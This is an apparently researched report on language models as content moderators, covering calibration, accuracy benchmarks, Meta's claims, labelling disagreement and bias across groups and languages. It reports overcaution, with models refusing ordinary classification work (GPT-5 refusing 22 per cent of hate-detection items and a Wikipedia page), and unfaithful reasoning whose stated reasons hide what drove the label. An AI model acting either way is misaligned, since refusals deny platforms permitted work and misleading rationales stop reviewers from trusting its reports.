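If the number for "yes" is 2 higher than the number for "no", the score is 0.88. Shieldstral treats a post that scores above 0.5 as a violation.

The formula does not ensure that a post scoring 0.88 has an 88 per cent chance of breaking the rule. If a model is well calibrated, about 88 per cent of the posts that score around 0.88 are violations. Researchers usually test calibration by grouping decisions with similar confidence and comparing the average confidence in each group with the share that were right, as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) explains. If a model is 90 per cent confident in 100 decisions and correct in 70 of them, the gap for that group is 0.2. The average gap over all groups is the calibration error.

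*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models as moderators, found calibration errors from 0.127 to 0.368. The model with the largest error, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged too many posts. Its error was only 0.03 on harmful posts but 0.73 on harmless ones, so it was often confidently wrong about harmless posts. A platform can't rely on the low error for harmful posts, because it doesn't know beforehand which posts are harmful. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee good moderation, since the model with the lowest overall error missed more harmful posts than any other.

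In *Safety-Flag*, every model's confidence was better calibrated when the model was asked to state it than when it was calculated. One possible reason is that developers train chat models on people's ratings of their answers, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* reports that this training may distort the models' underlying probabilities.

Platforms can correct for poor calibration by testing the model on posts with known answers. Suppose only 65 per cent of the warning screens with a confidence between 80 and 90 are correct. The platform would raise its threshold above 80, so the market photograph would now go to a moderator. The test posts should resemble those the model will receive, because a score that is reliable when half the posts are violations will be far too high when one in a hundred is. Wang and colleagues drew their test videos from the filter's output for this reason.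 The platform should check calibration again whenever the model or the policy changes.

### Why the stated reason may not be the cause

The model cited rule 2 because the caption reports an event. That is a good reason for a warning screen, but it may not be why the model chose that label. The newspaper's name might have been the deciding factor, and the same picture and caption might have been removed if an unknown account had posted them.

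A language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what came before, so the stated reason can influence the label only if the model writes the reason first. Even then, the reason may leave out something that affected the label. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises several experiments in which hidden hints changed models' answers without appearing in their stated reasoning. OpenAI warns that the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was given.

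Matton (2025) measured the problem in *Walk the Talk?* by changing one feature of a question at a time and recording whether the answer changed. In a task about social bias, some explanations hid the influence of bias on the answer. A platform could run the same test on the market photograph, without anyone having to look at it, by resubmitting it under a different account name. If the label changes, the model's stated reason was incomplete.

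Stated reasons are still useful to a moderator or an appeal reviewer, who can check whether the cited rule fits the post. But more than one rule may seem to fit. When two models in the tests by Majumdar and colleagues disagreed about whether a post was rude, one tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the other the exceptions to it. Two of the researchers then judged which model had decided better in each case, and they agreed with each other only modestly more often than chance. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) sensibly argues that a plausible rationale is evidence that a model can write rationales, not that it has identified what caused the decision.

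### When the model refuses

Developers train general-purpose models not to produce harmful content, and this training can also stop a model from classifying it. In tests by Yang and colleagues, commercial models refused to describe 12.9 per cent of videos. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) found that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, refused 22 per cent of the items in a hate-detection task, though most of the other models tested rarely refused. A procedure that presented the task as judging content rather than generating it cut GPT-5's refusals to 6.5 per cent.

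Sometimes the model never receives the post, because companies that sell access to models often run separate filters on the input. These filters blocked some of the posts in the study by Chou and colleagues, who counted every block as a "yes". That was reasonable in a study of rude, intolerant and threatening posts. On a platform, counting blocks this way would remove the market photograph, because a general filter for violent images doesn't apply rule 2. If the platform counted blocks as a "no", praise for the bombing could stay up.

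The remaining option is to send refused posts to a moderator. Moderators would then receive the posts that the model's safety settings had flagged as graphic or hateful, which is the material that automation was supposed to spare them. ByteDance trained its own model partly to avoid refusals, but it needed trained human annotators to correct the descriptions of violating videos and match each video to the rule it broke.

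## How accurate the models are

Before a platform gives a model a whole review queue, it needs to know how many mistakes the model makes across everything people post, and of which kinds. Published test results vary widely. One safety model scored an F1 of 0.91 on one sample of Bluesky posts and 0.13 on another. Much of the variation comes from how researchers choose the posts and who decides the correct labels.

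### Four samples from Bluesky

Majumdar and colleagues built a test called ModerationBench from Bluesky, which makes both its posts and its moderation decisions public. They collected 1.14 billion posts from March to December 2025, along with the labels that Bluesky's moderation service had applied, and drew four sets of 1,000 posts:

- Random posts, in equal numbers from each month.
- Moderated posts, which carry one of nine Bluesky labels, in roughly equal numbers. Image-recognition software applies six of the labels (pornography, sexual images, sexual cartoons, nudity, graphic media and self-harm). Human moderators apply the other three (rude, intolerant and threatening).
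- Near-moderated posts, which closely resemble moderated ones but which Bluesky had left alone.
- Safe posts, from the verified accounts of news media, universities, scientific bodies, governments and charities.

Two researchers independently labelled every post, using Bluesky's published definitions and considering text and images together. After a trial on 100 posts, they added rules for difficult cases such as artistic nudity and figurative threats. A third researcher settled the remaining disagreements. The researchers judged 2.7 per cent of the random posts harmful, along with 83.7 per cent of the moderated posts, 34.6 per cent of the near-moderated posts and none of the safe posts.

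"Harmful" here includes crude insults, as well as adult images that Bluesky permits if they are labelled, so the 2.7 per cent is not comparable with the rates of violence or bullying that other platforms publish.

The researchers then gave several models the posts and the full written policy. The table shows the scores of the four they examined most closely, with Bluesky's own system for comparison. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

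| System | Precision, random posts | Recall, random posts | F1, random posts | F1, moderated posts | F1, near-moderated posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Bluesky's system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0 |

On random posts, Gemini 3.5 did best, with nearly three times the F1 of Bluesky's system. Bluesky's system flagged nothing wrongly but found only about one in eight harmful posts.

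These scores are based on very few posts. A rate of 2.7 per cent implies about 27 harmful posts in the random set, but the published recall scores fit 24 better. If there were 24, Gemini caught 16, GPT-5.6 caught 14 and Bluesky caught 3. The gap between the language models and Bluesky is too large to attribute to chance, but Gemini caught only two more posts than GPT-5.6. A 95 per cent confidence interval for Gemini's recall runs from about 0.47 to 0.82. The difference in false positives is more reliable, since GPT-5.6 flagged about 31 harmless posts and Gemini about 13.

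The comparison is also a little unfair to Bluesky. The models received the same published definitions that the researchers used for labelling, while Bluesky's moderators work from more detailed, unpublished rules. Those rules may allow some of the posts that Bluesky "missed".

The scores on moderated posts are much less impressive than they look. Because 83.7 per cent of those posts are harmful, a system that flagged every post would score an F1 of 0.91. Bluesky scores 0.91 for this reason, since the set contains only posts it had flagged. The models' 0.92 is only slightly better. Bluesky's score of zero on near-moderated posts also follows from how the posts were selected, because the researchers picked only posts that it had not labelled.

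The share of harmless posts that a model wrongly flags is more revealing, and can be calculated from the published precision and recall. For Gemini, it is about 1.5 per cent in the random set, 11 per cent in the near-moderated set and roughly two-thirds in the moderated set. None of the four models flagged any posts in the safe set. False positives are therefore concentrated among posts that look like violations, and a test that took its harmless examples from university press offices would produce almost none.

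### What the scores mean for a million posts

Suppose a platform receives a million posts, of which 2.7 per cent (27,000) are harmful, and Gemini does as well as it did on the random set.

- It catches 0.67 × 27,000 = 18,090 harmful posts.
- It misses the other 8,910.
- It flags 18,090 / 0.55 = about 32,890 posts altogether, so about 14,800 of the flagged posts are harmless.

These figures are inexact because the sample is small. Given the confidence interval above, the number caught could range from about 12,700 to 22,100.

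If the platform acts on every flag automatically, it labels or removes about 14,800 posts by mistake. If moderators check the flags first, they review 32,890 posts instead of a million, and more than half of those are harmful. Either way, the 8,910 harmful posts the model misses stay up unless somebody reports them. Bluesky's own system, with a recall of 0.12, would miss about 23,760.

Most kinds of graphic material make up much less than 2.7 per cent of posts. If 0.27 per cent of the million posts broke the rule and the model wrongly flagged harmless posts at the same rate as before, it would catch 1,809 violations and wrongly flag about 15,200 posts, so precision would fall to 11 per cent.

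### Rules, examples and specialised models

When Majumdar and colleagues gave models the full policy instead of one-line definitions of the labels, the share of random posts flagged roughly halved, and F1 rose by up to 25 per cent. Gemma and Qwen gave 95 to 96 per cent of posts the same verdict at every level of detail, but when nearly all posts are harmless, changing a few verdicts in every hundred is enough to halve the number of flags. The specific rules on what each label covers helped more consistently than the general principles behind them.

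Replacing the written rules in the prompt with past decisions left Gemini's F1 almost unchanged at 0.59, but it made Gemma flag more content. Gemma's recall rose from 0.67 to 0.92, while its precision fell from 0.42 to 0.31.

Surprisingly, the models did worst when the prompt included the past violations most similar to the new post. Across ten models, the average false positive rate on random posts was 28.7 per cent with the most similar examples and 13.6 per cent with typical ones. Posts that the models wrongly called rude made up much of the increase. A likely explanation is that a harmless post looks rude when the prompt surrounds it with rude posts on the same subject.

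Adding examples to the prompt also raised the cost. Labelling all 4,000 posts with the full written policy cost about $41 with Gemini and $63 with GPT-5.6, or roughly $10,000 and $16,000 per million posts. With typical examples, the same job cost $113 with Gemini and $2,001 with GPT-5.6. Gemini's provider blocked at most 0.7 per cent of requests on moderated posts with the written policy, but up to 11.4 per cent with examples, mostly for posts with sexual images or self-harm.

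The two models the researchers tested that were trained specifically for safety did worse than a general one. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to check chatbot conversations against a fixed list of harms, scored an F1 of 0.14 on random posts under its own rules and 0.24 with Bluesky's. The general-purpose Llama 4 model it is based on scored 0.44. Llama Guard often missed insults and graphic images, even when the prompt included a policy defining them, and under its own rules it flagged 15 per cent of the safe posts.

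Shieldstral had the opposite problem. It caught 96 per cent of the harmful random posts, but only 7 per cent of its flags were correct, for an F1 of 0.13. It had scored 0.91 on moderated posts, where flagging nearly everything does not lower the score. The general-purpose Mistral model that Shieldstral is based on scored 0.35 on random posts.

### Small models on a single graphics card

A platform that doesn't want to send users' posts to another company, or pay for each one, can run an open-weight model itself. Chou and colleagues compared three such models, each small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, with four commercial ones, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tested how well the models identified rudeness, intolerance and threats in 3,306 English text posts from Bluesky.

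The open-weight and commercial models overlapped in accuracy. Recall, often called sensitivity, was 81 to 97 per cent for the open-weight models and 72 to 98 per cent for the commercial ones, depending on the model and the category. Specificity, the share of harmless posts correctly left alone, was 91 to 100 per cent for the open-weight models and 93 to 99 per cent for the commercial ones. No model was best in all three categories. For rudeness, according to the results, the models caught 95 to 98 per cent of rude posts and left alone 91 to 96 per cent of harmless ones. This contradicts the abstract, which states that they were better at leaving harmless posts alone than at catching rude ones.

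These recall scores are far higher than those on ModerationBench's random set, although the posts come from the same network. Most of the gap is explained by how the harmful posts were selected. Chou and colleagues took theirs from posts that Bluesky had already labelled, and calculated these scores only on posts where Bluesky and two of the researchers agreed. Gemini 3.5's recall was also 0.97 on ModerationBench's moderated posts, but it dropped to 0.67 on harmful posts from the ordinary stream, many of which Bluesky had missed. Violations that a platform has already found are probably easier to detect than the rest.

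Counting blocked posts as a "yes" also inflated some of the commercial models' scores. In the threat test, Microsoft's content filter blocked 324 posts before they reached GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's score includes some threats that the filter caught.

If 1 per cent of posts are rude, even a model that catches 98 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 4 per cent of the others will wrongly flag about four posts for every rude one it finds. The result still matters for cost, because a small platform can get comparable performance on text from hardware it already owns.

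### Video and professional reviewers

Neither Bluesky study included video, which makes up much of the most disturbing material. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025), one of the few public comparisons of models with professional reviewers on video, tested six models on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are now outdated.

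The researchers work for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid appearing beside unsuitable videos, and the categories reflect that business. The three categories, with 500 videos for each, were drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content, which an alcohol brand would want to avoid. People and models judged at most the first 60 seconds of each video. The models answered a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the video featured alcohol, and a single "yes" put the video in the category.

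| Reviewer | F1, all categories | Recall on death, injury and conflict | Cost for 1,500 videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional reviewers | 0.98 | 0.96 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.91 | 0.95 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.91 | 0.91 | $28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 0.72 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.64 | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 0.86 | 0.76 | $459 |

GPT-4o's recall of 0.64 means that it missed about 99 of the 276 videos of death, injury or conflict. Part of the reason may be that it received only still frames from each change of shot, while Gemini received the video file itself. Gemini 2.0 Flash's F1 score in this category rose from 0.79 with only the text and transcript to 0.91 when the video was added. GPT-4o scored 0.77 without the frames and 0.76 with them.

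Gemini caught almost as many of the violent videos as the reviewers did, but it produced more false positives. Its overall precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 23 per cent of the harmless videos, compared with about 2 per cent for the reviewers. Because more than half the videos in the test were violent, these errors lowered its F1 score by only a few points. On a platform where one video in a hundred is violent, nearly all of its flags would be wrong, unless ordinary videos are much easier to recognise as harmless than those in the test.

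The reviewers cost about 65 cents a video and Flash-Lite about 2 cents. Levi and colleagues counted the reviewers' paid hours and the models' computing, but not the cost of people writing the prompts and checking the results. With a gap of 35 to 1, that work could cost many times as much as the computing and Flash-Lite would still be cheaper.

The study is much weaker evidence about traumatic content, because the researchers removed extremely graphic and explicit videos before releasing the dataset. The public evidence is therefore thinnest for the videos that moderators would most like a model to review for them.

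### Meta's numbers and their denominators

Meta can test its models on real queues, including graphic videos, but it publishes only a few results. In November 2026, the company told the *Guardian* that its newer AI systems make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people "when enforcing against violating content" and find 10 per cent more actual violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, the tests have taken place since March.

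Both percentages are relative to the performance of human reviewers, which Meta has not disclosed. Suppose reviewers removed 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly. With 10 per cent more violations found and 13 per cent fewer mistakes, the model would remove 990 posts correctly and 87 wrongly, raising precision from 90 to 92 per cent. If the reviewers had been right about only 500 of the 1,000, the same improvements would raise precision from 50 to 56 per cent. The 10 per cent figure also does not measure how many violations the model missed. In the first example, the model would have found 99 per cent of violations if there were 1,000 in total, but 33 per cent if there were 3,000.

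The figures are also averages, and the results for separate policies vary widely. Meta (2026) announced in March that an early system had caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. If the later averages include gains that large, other areas must have improved by less than average, and some may have got worse. Meta has not published a separate comparison for graphic violence.

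Employees told the *Guardian* that the systems often remove posts they should leave up and have trouble with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. That account and Meta's can both be true. A model could improve the average by doing much better than people on common violations in English, even if it did worse on difficult posts in Amharic. The employees also hear mainly about the failures, whereas test results include the successes.

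Meta's best-known figure covers enforcement by both people and software. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put wrongly removed content at less than 0.1 per cent of everything posted on Facebook and Instagram. The same report gives precision of more than 90 per cent for removals on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. The 0.1 per cent figure is small mainly because Meta removes less than 1 per cent of all content, so precision matters more to people whose posts are removed.

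Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports at least 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in three months. Together that is more than half a million a day. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram by the first half of 2026.

An overall precision of 91 per cent could also hide very poor precision on violence. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam a quarter but on fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. If it removed 300 million pieces of spam with 92 per cent precision and 10 million violent posts with 60 per cent, its overall precision would still be 91 per cent. Meta calculates precision for separate types of harm to count its mistakes, so it could publish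 those figures.

Precision also leaves out violating posts that Meta failed to remove, because people measure it by relabeling a sample of removed posts, as Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes. A company can therefore improve its precision by looking for fewer violations. The digital-rights group SMEX made this objection when Meta reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between late 2024 and early 2025, after it cut back proactive enforcement against less serious violations. Meta said in the same announcement that the prevalence of violations was largely unchanged in most areas.

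Prevalence is the best check Meta publishes on missed content, though it depends on events as well as enforcement. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 per cent to 0.07–0.08 per cent. Meta attributes the fall to language models. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16 per cent to 0.20–0.21 per cent, and Meta attributes the rise to real-world events. Both explanations are hard to test without a comparison group.

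### Who decides the correct answer

Every score so far depends on labels written by people, who sometimes disagree. Majumdar and colleagues report strong agreement between their two annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.813, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

That figure covers all 4,000 posts, including 1,000 safe ones on which nobody disagreed. In the random set, the annotators at first disagreed about 31 posts, more than they finally judged harmful. If each annotator had flagged about as many posts as are in the final list of harmful ones, their kappa on that set would have been only about 0.4. They settled 21 of the disagreements by discussion and left 10 to a third researcher. Another team using the same definitions could have produced a noticeably different list, which would have changed all the precision and recall scores.

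Agreement was much worse on the moderated posts that Gemma and Qwen had labelled differently. When two of the researchers judged which model's label was better, their kappa was only 0.27. One such post, "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie", was labelled a threat by Gemma and safe by Qwen. When one model labelled a post rude and the other labelled it safe, the two researchers made the same choice in only 40 per cent of cases. Since such posts have no settled correct label, a model can score well on them only by luck.

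Ordinary disagreement between people therefore limits what a test can show. In the rudeness test by Chou and colleagues, pairs of human judges agreed on 83 to 92 per cent of posts, and the models agreed with Bluesky's moderators on 84 to 91 per cent. A model that judged better than any of the people would not stand out in these figures, because each time it improved on a human decision, the difference would count as an error.

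The choice of answer key can reverse the ranking of people and models. Suppose a panel of experts labels 100 posts, an ordinary reviewer agrees with the panel on 90 of them, and a model agrees on 92. The model scores higher when the panel's labels are the key. If the reviewer's labels are the key instead, the reviewer scores 100 and the model scores 82, assuming the two made their mistakes on different posts.

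Levi and colleagues came close to that second arrangement. They used their reviewers' labels as the answer key, and a senior colleague checked and corrected a sample. The reviewers could lose points only where the senior colleague overruled them. In one case, all six models put a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, in the death and injury category. The reviewer had not, and the senior colleague agreed with the models. If that video had been outside the checked sample, the models' six correct answers would have been marked wrong. At Meta, the most experienced reviewers set the standard, so ordinary reviewers can score lower than the model if they are measured against the same standard.

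The reviewers in the two cases were probably not equally accurate either. If Zefr's reviewers earned $20 an hour, 65 cents would pay for nearly two minutes per video. The moderators in India had 15 to 20 seconds per item, so they would probably make more mistakes, and a less accurate model could beat them. The finding that professional reviewers did better than models in 2025 is therefore compatible with Meta's claim that its models do better than its reviewers in 2026, even if the models hadn't improved in between.

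Models also score higher on easy material. In *Guardians of digital safety*, AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested language models on existing collections of text, including posts from X, Amazon reviews and news articles, and found high accuracy with few false positives and false negatives. These texts don't require a model to interpret an image or follow a conversation, and violations may be more or less common in them than on a real platform.

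The human labels used to score models can also change over time. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) records that the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 to 0.09–0.11 per cent in a single quarter. Meta attributes the rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, rather than to a change in the posts. Meta has since begun using AI to help measure prevalence. If the models that measure prevalence miss the same violations as the models that remove violating posts, those violations will be counted as harmless.

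A fairer comparison would give the same random posts to the model and to moderators working under their normal time limits, and score both against an independent panel. It would need far more posts than ModerationBench has. To estimate a recall of about 0.67 to within 5 percentage points, the panel would have to find about 340 violations. It would have to label about 12,600 random posts to find that many at a prevalence of 2.7 per cent, and about 170,000 at 0.2 per cent, which is close to Facebook's figure for violent and graphic content. Researchers could reduce the number by sampling more heavily from posts that a classifier flags as likely violations and weighting the results, but they would then learn less about the violations the classifier misses. With either method, several people would have to view each of the 340 or so violations.

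## What the models get wrong and why

False positives mostly affect posts that look like violations, so they fall more heavily on people who write such posts regularly. Anti-racism campaigners, for example, quote racists, and human rights groups publish pictures of the dead. Models also miss some abusive posts because the posts contain no abusive words or are in a language the model handles badly.

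### Missing and misread context

Sometimes the model doesn't receive the context it needs. The Star's *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job* gives the example of a player who says "I'm going to kill you" while streaming *Call of Duty*. The player is probably talking about the game, but a model that receives only a transcript of that sentence can't distinguish it from a real threat. The platform's software could add the game's title and the preceding messages to the prompt, at some extra cost. Majumdar and colleagues left the surrounding conversation out of their tests, so their results can't show how many errors this would prevent.

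In other cases the model has the context but gives it too little weight. Members of some groups use slurs about themselves in a friendly or defiant way, which linguists call reclaiming. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested models on three slurs, using posts that people had labelled as reclaimed or derogatory. Llama Guard 3, the predecessor of the safety model that did badly on Bluesky posts, flagged reclaimed uses of two of the slurs at high rates. It also put reclaimed and derogatory posts in similar hazard categories, mainly hate.

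Models can also misjudge posts that repeat hateful language to explain or oppose it. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked chat models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages. GPT-5 refused to repeat the page "Ethnic stereotype" because it "contains derogatory stereotypes about protected groups". Refusing to repeat a page is different from removing a post, but moderation on a live platform can make the same mistake. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, found that automated moderation on the streaming site Twitch silenced some empowering speech and let bigotry through.

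Dai and colleagues also ran the Wikipedia pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a service that scores text for several types of harm. It flagged 2.4 per cent of them, or about 75 pages, mostly for violence (81.5 per cent of the flagged content). The flagged pages included one on human rights violations in Turkmenistan and several on television police dramas. In describing the service, OpenAI treats neutral accounts of violence in context as acceptable, so many of these flags were probably mistakes even by its own standard.

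Customers can't add an exception for history or journalism to the endpoint, but they can write one into the prompt of a general-purpose model. Tests with Bluesky's full policy showed that better instructions reduce false positives. Written exceptions would probably also help with some of the errors moderators described to The Star, such as detecting a bare breast but failing to apply the rule that allows pictures of breastfeeding. There seems to be no public test of how well such exceptions work on footage of real atrocities, where a wrong removal can hide evidence of a crime.

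### Hostility without hateful words

Models make the opposite error with irony and insinuation, missing harmful content because the words look harmless. One tweet in a 2025 benchmark reads "I just saw a woman masterfully parallel park thats a first for me". Annotators labelled it sexist. OpenAI's moderation service flagged it, but the safety models Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma classed it as safe.

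*Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) builds its benchmark from ten human-labelled text datasets from earlier research, about 263,000 items in all. It reduces every label to "safe" or "unsafe" and keeps a tenth of the items for testing. On macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe items, OpenAI's service scored 0.77, Llama Guard 0.74 and ShieldGemma 0.61. The moderation models averaged 0.92 on test sentences written by a GPT model. The paper concludes that the models do well on the tidy, explicit hate speech in synthetic tests but badly on the way people write.

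That is probably true, but the labels exaggerate the gap. The benchmark labels "Truth is ate yellow snow as a child" unsafe, so OpenAI's service and Llama Guard lost a point for calling it safe. It also labels a tweet about police firing tear gas at a crowd chanting "peace and harmony" unsafe, apparently because an earlier study had used the tweet to measure force at protests. In the collection of Reddit comments containing slurs, 98 per cent of the items are labelled unsafe, including some non-derogatory uses and words with an innocent second meaning. A model that correctly left up a comment discussing a slur could lose points, and a model trained on these labels would learn to remove such comments.

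Machlovi and colleagues trained a model on the other nine-tenths of the data. It scored 0.89 on the benchmark, far ahead of the other models. But on five other collections it scored between 0.42 and 0.56 and never beat Llama Guard. It had mostly learned how the benchmark's ten collections were labelled, which is of limited use to a platform with its own rules.

Newer models may not have solved the problem. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (2026), Becker, Jongen and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, label about 7,800 texts that people had already judged. Its F1 for hate speech was 0.865, almost the same as the 0.864 that the best older, specialised detector had scored on the same collection. Language models wrote those texts, so the texts probably contain less irony than real posts. Becker and colleagues also cite a benchmark of hostile posts phrased as reasoned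 arguments, on which many systems that detect explicit hate still fail.

### Different scores for different groups

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025), the largest public comparison of AI systems on hate speech, tested how much the verdict depends on the system and on the group targeted. The researchers built 958,500 hateful sentences, using every combination of parts once. Each sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added a hostile phrase. Most also included one of 70 incitements, from mild suggestions of exclusion to specific calls for harm. (The paper mentions 55 hostile phrases, but the total fits 54.) Because each group appeared in the same 7,668 sentences, any difference in scores between groups had to come from the group's name. The researchers added about 379,000 positive and neutral sentences to check for false positives.

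Seven systems scored the sentences from 0 to 1: the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and the French company Mistral, four general-purpose models, and Google's Perspective API, an older service that scores text for toxicity. Average scores on the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's endpoint. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation across the seven systems was more than 0.2.

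The systems gave the highest and most consistent scores to attacks based on sexual orientation (0.82 on average), race (0.79) and gender (0.77). Scores were lower and less consistent for attacks based on class (0.58) or education (0.56), and for attacks on interest groups such as animal rights activists (0.50). The table shows the average scores six of the systems gave to the same hostile sentences about two groups.

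| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation endpoint | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective API | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 0.42 | 0.81 |

The systems score on different scales, and their scores are not removal rates. Mistral's endpoint flags a sentence above about 0.63 and OpenAI's above about 0.40, so only OpenAI's would flag a sentence that scores 0.5. But differences in scale can't explain all the results in the table, because OpenAI's endpoint scored attacks on Christians nearly twice as high as the same attacks on "woke people", while Mistral's scores for the two groups were almost equal.

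Some of that disagreement is about definitions. Many hate speech rules protect people's religion but not their political opinions, and a system built on such a rule should score attacks on religious and political groups differently. Fasching and Lelkes gave the general-purpose models no definition because they wanted to find out what each model classifies as hate speech by default. A platform that supplied its own policy would remove some of the disagreement, but not necessarily all of it, since scores also differed for groups that nearly every policy protects. Attacks on Asian people, for example, averaged 0.999 on Mistral's endpoint and 0.63 on Perspective.

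The scores for positive sentences also mix error and disagreement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored sentences such as "All [slur] are great people", with slurs for Black people, between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's endpoint scored them between 0.02 and 0.14. Neither set of scores is plainly wrong, because a compliment that uses a slur may still be an insult. Mistral's endpoint scored positive sentences about the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99. Fasching and Lelkes treat these flags as false positives, but they would be correct on a platform that bans praise of hate groups.

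All seven systems are now old, and the sentences are English templates rather than real posts. But at least one later model also treated groups unevenly. In tests by Becker and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's F1 score was 0.96 on texts about Christians, but 0.77 for non-binary people, 0.76 for Black people and 0.75 for Asian people. Overall, it labeled 748 harmless texts as hateful and missed 270 hateful ones.

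More precise instructions may help. *xList-Hate* (2026) reviews evidence that language models have no single stable notion of hate speech, and proposes replacing one broad question with a checklist. With separate questions on whether the target is a protected group and whether the post dehumanises that group, a platform can at least see which answer caused a disagreement.

### Languages and dialects

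Language models learn from text, and far less text exists in Hausa or Sinhala than in English. Developers also have fewer labelled posts in those languages and fewer people who can check the results. Fasching and Lelkes cite a 2024 test in which ChatGPT detected hate speech poorly in English and worse in other languages. Becker and colleagues cite a more recent benchmark of South-East Asian languages on which models still fail, especially on slang and implicit hate. But they also mention a safety model that has improved moderation across 17 languages.

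Models make mistakes with dialects even within a well-covered language. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) added explicit and implicit markers of the speaker's ethnicity to English texts and asked four language models whether each text was hate speech. Some verdicts flipped, and how often depended on the ethnicity, the type of marker and the size of the model. A TikTok moderator who reviews Dutch videos told The Star that AI couldn't replace him because it missed regional context, such as Flemish dialects.

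Translation is another source of error. During Brazil's 2026 election, President Lula's campaign complained that Meta's automatic translation had turned "Flávio futuro presidiário" (Flávio, future prisoner) into "Flávio future president" (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*). This was not a moderation decision, but if a platform translates posts into English before a model judges them, one wrong word can turn an insult into praise.

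Meta says that its newer systems cover the languages of 98 per cent of people online, whereas its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. It also says they can understand more cultural nuance, including regional code words, slang and the meanings of emoji. But a system can cover a language and still make wrong decisions in it. The results Meta published with these claims concern scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, and it did not break them down by language. Its one example of nuance is a fake sporting goods shop, which the system spotted from the real brand's logo, the unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. The example is useful, but it is little evidence of how the system handles an ethnic insult in Amharic.

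But the previous arrangements were often dreadful. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* reports that Facebook had only two people to review posts in Sinhala when anti-Muslim riots broke out in Sri Lanka in 2018. In 2024 Meta approved 14 of 22 test advertisements that contained hate speech against Muslims, in English and four Indian languages. A language model could be much worse in Sinhala than in English and still be an improvement for people in Sri Lanka.

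### What moderators and employees report

People who work with these systems describe many more errors than the companies do. Bloomberg interviewed 13 moderators for the article in The Star, and all but one said their AI tools made their jobs harder. Zhanerke Kadenova, a moderator in Kazakhstan, said the tool's suggestions were wrong about 80 per cent of the time. A TikTok moderator who reviews videos from sub-Saharan Africa put the failure rate at up to 70 per cent. In one video, the system had pointed to the car's fuel gauge instead of the speedometer, which read 200 kilometres an hour.

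Those percentages cover only the posts that reach moderators, so they are not error rates for the whole system. Suppose a system settles 95 posts out of 100 correctly by itself and sends the other five to a moderator with a suggested decision for each, and four of those suggestions are wrong. The moderator would see the system fail 80 per cent of the time, although it is wrong about only 4 per cent of all posts. The moderators may also have used older tools than the ones Meta introduced in 2026, and they had reason to worry about their jobs. Their accounts are better evidence of the kinds of error that occur than of how often errors occur.

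Meta employees complained to the *Guardian* about lost nuance in languages other than English. Their complaint fits the published research on languages, and Meta cannot refute it with its average figures. Meta could settle the matter by publishing error rates for each language.

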